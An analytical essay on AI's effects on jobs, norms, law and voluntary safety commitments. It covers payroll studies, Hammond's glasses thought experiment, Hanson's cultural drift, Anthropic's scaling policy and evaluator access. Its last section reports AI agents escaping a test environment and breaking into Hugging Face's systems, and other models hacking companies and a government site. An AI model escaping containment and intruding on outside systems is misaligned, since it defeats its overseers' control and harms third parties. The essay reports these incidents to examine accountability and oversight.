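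If new work takes one to three years to show up in official figures, the true dip of 0.23 per cent would appear to be between 0.6 and 1.0 per cent. A government that relied on those figures might respond to a problem that was already going away. It could also miss some new work entirely. In 2024 the United States added 1.56 million businesses without employees and 0.89 million private payroll jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count does not show that AI caused the increase. But regular unemployment insurance does not cover the self-employed, and no employer withholds their tax. If AI moves work from payrolls to businesses like these, more people will work without unemployment insurance.

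### Engels' pause

British industrialisation is the obvious test of whether markets pass the gains from new technology on to workers. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices:

| | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. He argues that the new machinery made capital scarce and profitable. Profits took a growing share of income, and capital owners invested much of it. Once there was enough capital for the available workers, wages grew faster than output. Other historians put more weight on population growth, war and food prices, and Gregory Clark's wage figures show larger early gains than the series Allen used.

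The labour market took about sixty years to adjust. Someone who entered a mill at 15 in 1790 was likely to die before wages caught up. Slow change did not protect workers. Output per worker rose by only about 0.6 per cent a year while wages lagged. A slow transition limits how many people are looking for work at once, but it does not ensure that workers share in the gains.

Welfare policy did little to end the pause in wage growth. Parliament made poor relief harsher in 1834 and introduced unemployment insurance only in 1911, long after wages had recovered. In Allen's account, wages rose because the new capital needed people to work with it. AI that can do the work alone may not create the same demand for workers.

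### Politics and inertia

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers what could happen if capital no longer needed people. He argues that the industrial revolution caused so much upheaval that all advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. Leaders also had a practical reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because a country's output and military strength depended on its population. If AI and robots supplied both, that reason would disappear.

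Carvalho thinks AI might not produce a surge in growth without competition policy and changes to political institutions. A few AI companies could come to dominate the economy and turn their market power into political power. People might also stop learning difficult skills that machines already have, which would lower human productivity and make people even easier to replace. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

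Carvalho's argument gives a reason to act early that the simpler arithmetic does not. A late unemployment benefit still helps when it arrives, but if workers lose their bargaining power first, they may never get one. Pensions are a partial counterexample. Retired people supply little labour, yet rich democracies pay them large sums, mainly because they vote. His scenario therefore also requires votes to lose much of their influence, which is possible but is a further assumption.

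Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is much more optimistic about technology but also worries about institutions. He co-chaired a French government commission on AI that reported in 2024. He estimates, by analogy with earlier technologies, that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, compared with 1.3 for electricity. According to INSEAD, his main concern is that governments, regulators and schools may adapt too slowly for countries to benefit fully.

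Aghion expects few jobs to disappear. His team surveyed 9,000 French firms between 2018 and 2020 and found that employment at those using AI grew relative to similar firms that did not use it. His commission concluded that fewer than 5 per cent of jobs face a genuine risk of displacement. But the survey predates ChatGPT. A firm that adopts AI may also grow by taking customers from rivals that then cut staff, so growth at adopters does not show that total employment rose.

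His evidence on competition is more relevant to new work. The rate at which Americans started new firms fell sharply after 2000, as large companies that had mastered digital technology expanded and bought others. Esposito and Zhang's reassuring history ends in 1998, before this decline. If new firms supply most of the replacement jobs, a competition authority that lets a few AI companies shut out newcomers may harm employment more than a badly run training scheme would.

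### What the employment data show

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment trends by age.

The study found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths had risen by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no such gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of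 them, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

The 19 per cent figure can mislead because it measures a gap between two groups. A graduate who becomes a nurse because nobody is hiring programmers lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2 per cent below its 2022 level, although total employment had grown by 6 per cent.

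Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated AI's causal effect. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original result. That explanation is now weaker, because the gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent in the year to June 2026, long after rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody knows how much of it.

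The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that American white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs short of the 33.4 million expected from its 2005 to 2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, most of the shortfall comes from workers who were never hired.

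This method is even less able than the payroll study to isolate AI's effect. It compares the present with an extended trend line, so the shortfall includes the effects of anything that changed the trend after 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic.

Evidence on entry-level vacancies conflicts. The same report found that the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes a study of 155 million postings in which the entry-level share across the economy reached 12.6 per cent in 2025, higher than in almost any of the previous eight years. Both could be right, since the first figure covers only AI-using industries and the second covers all employers. But neither figure measures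 hiring, and AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

Studies from other countries are also mixed. Researchers have found weaker hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in Britain, beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. That fits the American pattern, but a gap between more and less exposed jobs could also reflect other pressures on the same kinds of office work. According to Esposito and Zhang, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Danish administrative data. Their 2025 estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after adoption, but not effects that take longer to appear.

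Esposito and Zhang found no detectable effect of language models on jobs in 72 American industries up to early 2026. Industries more exposed to the models lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces, but the difference was smaller than its margin of error. In their model, this result is consistent with either a gain spread over seven years or no effect at all. A sudden gain would have cut paid hours by 4.6 per cent, a drop large enough to detect, so the data rule out a shock of that size.

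Chen's own test of wages has similar limits. Across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. More than half of that difference already existed between 2015 and 2019, and the rest could easily be due to chance.

### Can markets adjust unaided?

At the present pace, the case for leaving adjustment to markets is fairly strong. Even if AI caused the entire white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that is about 1 per cent of American employment over roughly four years, less than half the rate in the 40-year example. American employers already lay off or discharge around 20 million people a year, most of whom find other work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, and no government planned most of those jobs.

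But when markets adjust without help, they often do so largely through lower wages. In Esposito and Zhang's sudden case, paid hours recover within about three years, but only after real wages have dropped by 9 per cent. Workers with savings might manage, but many with a mortgage would not. Chen calculates that a typical creditworthy borrower's yearly risk of default rises from about 2 to 18 per cent after a permanent 20 per cent loss of income.

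Governments can support displaced workers without preventing firms from changing. Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, and the state supports them while they look for other work. INSEAD reports research by the economist Alexandra Roulet showing that this kind of safety net eliminates the extra illness and death that otherwise follow when a business closes. The economic adviser Gene Sperling would go further and use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers can bargain for better pay in a tight labour market.

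Current evidence also shows that neither markets nor existing benefits provide for graduates who cannot find a first job. Friedman valued payments that rise automatically when people lose their jobs, but these graduates have not lost one. American unemployment insurance requires a record of recent earnings, so someone looking for a first job usually gets nothing and does not appear in the count of claims. If AI affects hiring before it affects existing staff, unemployment insurance, the fastest part of the welfare system, will not respond to the first people AI harms.

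## Are cultural norms or formal governance better placed to shape the response to AI?

Graduates whom the benefit system misses usually fall back on their families. Custom often fills in like this when formal institutions lag, and the economist Samuel Hammond compared it with the alternatives in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays that opens with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone could suddenly buy cheap glasses that look ordinary but see through walls and clothing, and even work on old photographs. Somebody might spot a friend's cancer early, but nobody would have any privacy. Hammond describes three ways a society could respond:

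- People adopt new norms, accepting nudity and a life without much privacy.
- They adapt physically, with lead underwear and impenetrable walls for homes, offices and changing rooms.
- The government bans or restricts the glasses, inspects people's eyewear and punishes offenders.

Hammond considers the glasses barely a metaphor for AI, which can already locate bodies in a room from how they disturb a wifi signal. The nudification apps that the EU banned in December 2026 resemble the glasses even more closely, although the bodies they show are fabricated.

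The United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 with physical, legal and cultural changes all at once. Airports and border posts added security. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks and funded new surveillance. Travellers got used to searches that would have seemed outrageous before the attacks, partly out of fear and partly out of solidarity. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear later faded, but the formal security rules stayed, and officials used some of them against domestic threats.

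### The game behind the glasses

Hammond rejects a fourth option, in which everyone simply chooses not to use the glasses. He sees a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. He gives no numbers, but a small example shows how it works. Anna and Ben each decide whether to use the glasses, and Anna's payoffs are:

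| | Ben abstains | Ben uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Anna abstains | 3 | 1 |
| Anna uses them | 4 | 2 |

Anna gains exactly 1 by using the glasses, whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both use them and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had used them. Vinge applied the same logic to countries when he argued that laws and customs against superhuman machines would only let somebody else build them first.

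Now suppose other people detect a user with probability d and impose a sanction that lowers the user's payoff by s. Using the glasses then gives 4 − sd if Ben abstains and 2 − sd if he doesn't, while abstaining still gives 3 or 1. Abstaining is better only if sd is greater than 1. If sd is less than 1, the sanction hurts offenders without changing what anyone does.

The sanction for breaking a rule can be a fine or social disapproval. Suppose an offence gains the offender 1 unit. If losing a friend's respect is as bad as losing 2 units, disapproval deters offences only where people notice more than half of them. A fine of 50 units deters them even if inspectors catch only 3 per cent.

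People who deal with each other repeatedly don't need to arrange a sanction, because they can stop cooperating. Suppose that after each meeting there is a probability w that Anna and Ben will meet again, and that once either catches the other, both will use the glasses at every later meeting. If Anna is caught, she then loses 1 at each of those meetings, getting 2 instead of 3. The expected number of later meetings is w/(1 − w), so the sanction is s = w/(1 − w).

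| Chance of another meeting (w) | Sanction (s) | Detection needed (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | Impossible |
| 60% | 1.5 | More than 67% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 11% |
| 99% | 99 | Just over 1% |

Close colleagues can keep a norm going even if they notice only one breach in fifty, but strangers on a train can't, however observant they are.

Norms also weaken when too many people ignore them. Suppose disapproval from the whole group would make an offender worse off by 2, people notice 60 per cent of offences, and only those who abstain disapprove. If everyone takes part, the expected sanction is 1.2 and the norm holds. If a fifth of the group are outsiders who use the glasses and don't mind others doing so, the sanction falls to 0.96, which is too low to deter use. More people then start using the glasses, fewer are left to disapprove, and the norm collapses.

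Some harms are serious enough that even one person who ignores cultural norms is too many. Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, because most people are not sociopaths, but a small minority can still determine the rules for everyone. For example, many shared spaces ban peanuts even though fewer than 2 per cent of Americans are allergic to them. He worries that more and more shared spaces will operate like airports.

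| Use of AI | Do others notice? | Do they meet again? | Harm one person can do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague passes off a chatbot's report as her own | Often | Daily | Small | Norms |
| A stranger makes a fake nude from a photograph | Seldom | Rarely | Serious for each victim | Law aimed at the app |
| A novice asks a model for help with a pathogen | Almost never | No | Catastrophic | Law aimed at the developer |

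Authorities have almost no hope of catching the individual users of a nudification app, but they can inspect the companies that supply the apps and models. There are comparatively few of these companies, so they are far easier to watch than millions of users. Inspecting companies stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy.

Anna and Ben gain only 1 each when both abstain, so an inspection scheme whose burden exceeds 1 per person is not worth having, even if it works perfectly. Inspection will also punish some innocent people. Hammond mentions AI that can detect lies from a picture of someone's face with over 93 per cent accuracy. If such a test correctly classifies 93 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent, and the penalty is just large enough to deter users, an innocent person would lose about 0.08 on average, or 8 per cent of the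 gain from mutual abstention.

AI may make inspection much cheaper. In the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that between 1817 and 1905 the American federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. But AI can also make a law harder to enforce. American law forbids most employers to require lie-detector tests. If AI can detect lies from a hidden recording of an employee's face, she may never find out that the company has tested her.

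### What norms can do without a legislature

People can enforce norms where inspectors never go. A law can require a company to label its chatbot, but it can't settle whether using a chatbot to draft a condolence letter is rude. Hammond points out that even security in a shop or a public park depends largely on other people's goodwill.

Norms can also spread without a vote, because people copy groups that seem to be doing well. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in the Amazon, explains that even a norm that disadvantages each person who follows it can spread this way if it helps the group. Early Christian norms of mutual aid may be an example.

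Groups can copy only the practices they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with groups of lobster fishers, who can see the radio antennas on their neighbours' boats and copy them. They can't see a neighbouring group's good bookkeeping system, so it may spread only because groups without one fail. Similarly, newspapers can copy another paper's label on AI-written articles, but hospitals can't easily see whether another hospital double-checks AI diagnoses, so that habit may spread only as hospitals without it fail.

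Even norms that spread without legislation can take a long time to change. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys that began in 1981. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 per cent in the first Australian survey to 18 per cent in the latest. In Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. These changes took decades, whereas the AI Act went from proposal to law in 39 months.

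*The Evolution of Norms* describes a simple model of why some norms change and others don't. People in the model switch sides when the share of neighbours who disagree with them passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, everyone keeps switching and no shared norm forms. If it is high, opinions stop changing almost at once. Groups with lasting norms form only when the threshold is in between. If people hold their opinions about a new technology loosely at first and more firmly later, Collingridge's dilemma applies to norms as well as laws.

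Existing norms also limit which laws can pass. In Ivan's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that only Iran allows organ donation, by which he evidently means paid donation. A politician elsewhere who thought payment would save lives would have great trouble finding a majority.

After a law passes, norms affect how many offences people report. Suppose the fine for using the glasses is 100 and the police alone would catch one user in 500. The expected fine is 0.2, which is far too low to deter use. If bystanders find the glasses disgusting and report users, so that the police catch one in 50, the expected fine rises to 2 and the same law works. Enforcement of American Prohibition (1920–1933) suffered because many people saw nothing wrong with their neighbours' drinking and had little reason to report it.

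### Hanson's case that norms are getting worse

A strong norm can still be a bad one, and Hanson believes the process that used to weed out bad norms has broken down. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning that norms change without enough selection pressure to keep them adaptive. A norm is adaptive in his sense if the people who follow it survive and leave descendants, even if it is unkind or unfair.

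*Our Big Oops*, a post on Hanson's blog, compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the bends are gentle and the driver can see and steer well enough for the speed. Cultures stay adaptive, he argues, if there are many of them, if bad ones fail quickly, and if neither their surroundings nor their own customs change too fast. He thinks all four conditions have worsened:

| | About 1700 | Today |
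|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures and one global elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease | Mainly differences in birth rates |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled in about 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change in customs | Slow and reluctant | Activists and youth movements seek it out |

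On these figures, surroundings now change about fifty times faster, though the comparison is rough because one figure measures population and the other measures output. Hanson told Ivan that the young win at least three quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old. He doubts that they choose their causes with long-term survival in mind.

Hanson exempts technology and business practices, because one firm can usually try something new without waiting for everyone else, and competition shows whether it pays. He is concerned about rules that people enforce on whole societies at once, such as those on marriage, medicine and government.

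In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that most worries about AI are worries about the future, which AI might only bring forward. Even without AI, he expects wages to fall eventually to subsistence level and descendants to overrule their ancestors. Cultural drift is another of his seven examples. He concludes that there is less point in thinking about AI in particular. For institutions, however, the timing can be most of the problem, as it is with mass job losses.

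Drift matters for the response to AI because selection among cultures is slow. Suppose 1 per cent of the world's people adopt the right norm about children and AI companions, and as a result their numbers grow 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. It would take about 460 years for half the world to live by the norm. Hanson's own example is the Amish, who number about 400,000 and double every twenty years. He thinks that at this rate they would dominate the world in another couple of centuries, but they would need almost 290 years to match its present population. A society that needs workable norms about AI within a decade can't rely on birth rates to select them.

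### Do Hanson's premises hold?

Recent data fit poorly with the claim that cultures are becoming more uniform. Jackson and Medvedev used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions about values, and found that countries had moved apart on 27 of them. The spread in attitudes to homosexuality grew by 141 per cent. The questions with the sharpest divergence also include those on divorce, abortion and obedience in children, so Hanson can't dismiss these differences as shallow, as he does differences in food, clothing and holidays.

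The survey is only a partial answer to him. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and divergence on the most divisive questions levelled off in the last few rounds. National averages also reveal little about the global elite he has in mind. Even if countries have moved apart since 1981, the world surely has fewer independent cultures than it did in 1700.

Hanson's emphasis on selection is more doubtful, because people can drop a bad norm without dying out. Smith (2020) reviews the evidence in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* and finds that people seem to evaluate and redesign their norms where they can, rather than adopt them without question. The philosopher Lewens likewise argues in *Cultural selection* that selection is not needed to explain how cultures adapt. If enough people switched that the ratio of a norm's followers to everyone else grew by half each year, the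 norm could spread from 1 per cent of the population to 50 per cent in about eleven years.

Hanson replies that people mostly copy whoever has high status, and that the markers of status may be drifting too. This is a fair objection to blind imitation, but it is weaker where people can see the results. If a school bans chatbots from homework and its exam scores change, other schools can learn something from it, though evidence about AI companions would take much longer to arrive. Smith also stresses that people shape norms for their own benefit, which often but not always matches the group's. An AI company can promote norms that suit it, which is one reason to be cautious about the industry's voluntary rules.

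Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, accepts much of Hanson's diagnosis but not his forecast that shrinking populations will halt innovation in 50 to 100 years. It quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading scholars of cultural evolution, who think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation much less dependent on population size. Hanson concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts it will come in time. The essay calls this quite pessimistic, and recent AI progress supports that judgement.

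AI might also create the competition that Hanson thinks human culture lacks. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that markets could select among AI systems strongly enough to end drift, provided people neither love AIs too much nor hate them too much. People who loved AIs might protect them from the market, while people who hated them might pass laws tying AI to human values, which would stop AI cultures from adapting. Many people would regard such laws as the main purpose of governing AI. Markets select systems that earn money for their owners, and nothing in Hanson's argument ensures that those systems' norms would be good for anyone else.

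Cultural drift is not a reason to prefer law to norms. Hanson counts over-regulation and needlessly complex law among its probable symptoms, and a statute can be as uniform as any norm. The AI Act gives 27 countries one set of rules, which is convenient for companies but leaves fewer differences between countries to learn from. His argument better supports letting cities, firms and countries try different rules, formal and informal, wherever they could survive a mistake.

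### Norms and laws that grew up together

People have usually governed important technologies with both norms and law. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which also make other people's knowledge easier to use. A price, for instance, summarizes information about supply and demand for a buyer who knows little about either, and a language model does something similar with text people have written.

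These earlier technologies also did harm, and people built institutions to limit it. Those for print included editors, peer review and libel law. Those for markets and democracies included deposit insurance, election law and, in the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Print was governed by both norms and law, since peer reviewers rely mainly on professional norms and libel claimants on the courts. Farrell and colleagues emphasise that building these institutions took sustained effort by people inside and outside the industries concerned. The results were uneven and needed continual revision.

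This history is good evidence that norms and laws can support each other, but it gives little reason to expect them to arrive in time. New York's brokers made their first trading agreement in 1792, yet Congress did not create the Securities and Exchange Commission until 1934, five years after the stock market crash.

Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models should not be seen as intelligent agents. That part of their argument is less convincing now that AI agents complete research tasks that would take a person hours. If software can act without supervision, people have to direct their disapproval at the person or company that runs it, and bystanders may not know who that is.

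Farrell and colleagues also raise, but leave open, the question of whether AI will make culture more uniform, as Hanson fears. Models are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, so they could push culture towards the average. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few models how to behave, local norms may weaken. But developers could build models with different perspectives and have them debate one another, which might preserve some variety.

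Hammond draws on political theory to reach a similar view about norms and law. He borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoğlu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty depends on a balance between state and society. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak can't protect its citizens. AI could upset the balance in either direction, by giving governments cheap surveillance or by giving private groups powers that governments can't match. Hammond fears that some states would break up.

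Private rules fall between norms and law. A comedy club can take visitors' phones at the door, which makes detection easy, and turn away anyone who refuses. In the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond expects many places to ban AI devices that read people's thoughts from their faces. He also describes how quickly private rules can replace public ones. In New York, the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to 10 per cent in five years as ride-hailing apps grew, and customer ratings partly replaced licensing. But private rules mainly protect customers, and someone whom a passer-by scans on the street outside the club has no contract with anybody.

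### How visions of the future steer regulation

Culture also influences regulation through people's expectations of where a technology is heading. Jasanoff calls shared visions of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about "sociotechnical imaginaries". Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the idea to AI risk by comparing three influential texts:

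| Text | The future by default | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | Strict international limits and an "off switch" |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Growing abundance, unless regulators obstruct it | Free markets |
| The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute | AI entrenches existing inequality | Affected communities help design technology and can refuse it |

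The three disagree about almost everything else, but Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all of them present the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. This makes other policies look pointless. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, as though a system will carry the same risks wherever people use it. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which treats computing power as a measure of danger. They think more highly of Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies both catastrophic risks and everyday harms.

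The clearest case is the American reversal in January 2025. Fifteen months after Biden's executive order on AI, the new administration issued one that described AI as a race for global leadership and regulation as a possible hindrance. AI had kept advancing in roughly the same direction, so the technology alone does not explain the change. Formal governance still mattered, because it took an election to put the new vision into effect.

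A resemblance between a manifesto and a policy is weak evidence that one led to the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined only one text for each outlook, and they acknowledge that they have not shown how these ideas reach policymakers, which they suggest investigating through interviews. The resemblance also has simpler explanations. Companies lobby against regulation because it costs them money, whatever they believe about the future, and officials may choose a compute threshold because compute is easy to measure.

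Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather see governments run small trials, record the harm that AI actually does, compensate victims and revise the rules. South Korea did something like this in the pandemic, introducing drive-through testing and adjusting its measures as new data came in. The approach suits harms that show up quickly and leave time for correction, such as biased hiring software. It suits a catastrophe that allows no second attempt much less well. They reply that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents, but concede that the comparison with AI is disputed. Like Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, the comparison holds only if the first accidents are limited enough to learn from, as Three Mile Island was.

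## Have voluntary rules and professional norms moved faster than law?

Some of the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island came from the industry itself. The accident happened in March 1979, and by December American utilities had set up an institute to inspect their plants. Its standards are soft law, meaning written commitments, codes and standards that no court directly enforces. AI companies and academics have written many such rules, and some took weeks when a statute would have taken years.

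### The case for soft law

Gary Marchant, who made the fullest case for the pacing problem, thinks soft law is the best available answer to it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argues that a code of conduct is easy to try and to abandon, and isn't confined to one country. He recalls some people insisting 15 years earlier that only legislation could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specific to it in 2021.

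Soft law can have consequences without a court. Leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show they followed agreed standards, so those who ignore the standards lose their best chance of recognition. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that departs from its industry's code. Courts can also hold a company liable for harm because it broke a well-established code.

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that commitments were kept. Marchant also acknowledges that guidelines work better when following them helps a company, for example by making its products compatible with others, but AI guidelines often ask companies to give up profit.

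### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards at each one. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Part of the idea became law two years after Anthropic's first policy, when California's governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

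Anthropic dropped the promise to pause after 29 months, in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Vinge had predicted that competition would defeat this kind of restraint. Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

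The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Companies can adopt voluntary rules without waiting for a legislature, but they still need time to gather the evidence to apply them.

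Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the change but came to see it more favourably. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise was therefore always conditional, although many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them. The policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could mean an expensive delay. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular Risk Reports, though it still largely judges its own progress.

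Anthropic had loosened one promise before then. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released its first third-level model without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original rule.

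Anthropic may already have a model that crosses a threshold in its new policy, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who believes that Anthropic has since crossed the main threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Under version 3.0, crossing the main threshold would commit the company to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap, which it describes as nonbinding.

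Anthropic lists four versions of the policy between February and May 2026, a faster pace of revision than most legislatures could manage. The problem is that a company that can update its rules this easily can also weaken them.

### Access for outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and proposed placing independent evaluators inside them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

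Anthropic announced its first arrangement 33 days after the promise, and OpenAI announced four after 65 days. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the terms, which differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
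| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and safety records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

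Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Another evaluator, Transluce, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Zvi regards as an evaluator's main job.

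Critics told NPR that OpenAI's pilot arrangements with assessors fall far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It may do so, since these are pilots, but it has not said when assessors will get the access Altman described.

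Limits on publication already affect what the public can learn. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic began well before the new arrangement and is separate from it, but the company redacted most of the key evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, and it would also apply to a government inspector's report.

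Even with limited access, METR established something useful that nobody could have established from public information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But AI companies choose their evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement, while banks can do neither with their examiners. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it needs their permission to see anything. Its main sanction is to tell the public what a company withheld.

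### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated, and METR published their report 36 days later. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

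The UN's scientific panel on AI also examined the incident. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the panel called it one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that people could lose control of AI. Neither METR nor the panel could force OpenAI to hand over evidence.

The norm of disclosing similar incidents spread unevenly among AI companies. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three intrusions on 30 July, and Meta disclosed one on 5 August. Google confirmed only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, that its model had hacked three companies in May. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal an intrusion into a government health statistics site, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The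 public learned of the 18 June intrusion 98 days after it happened.

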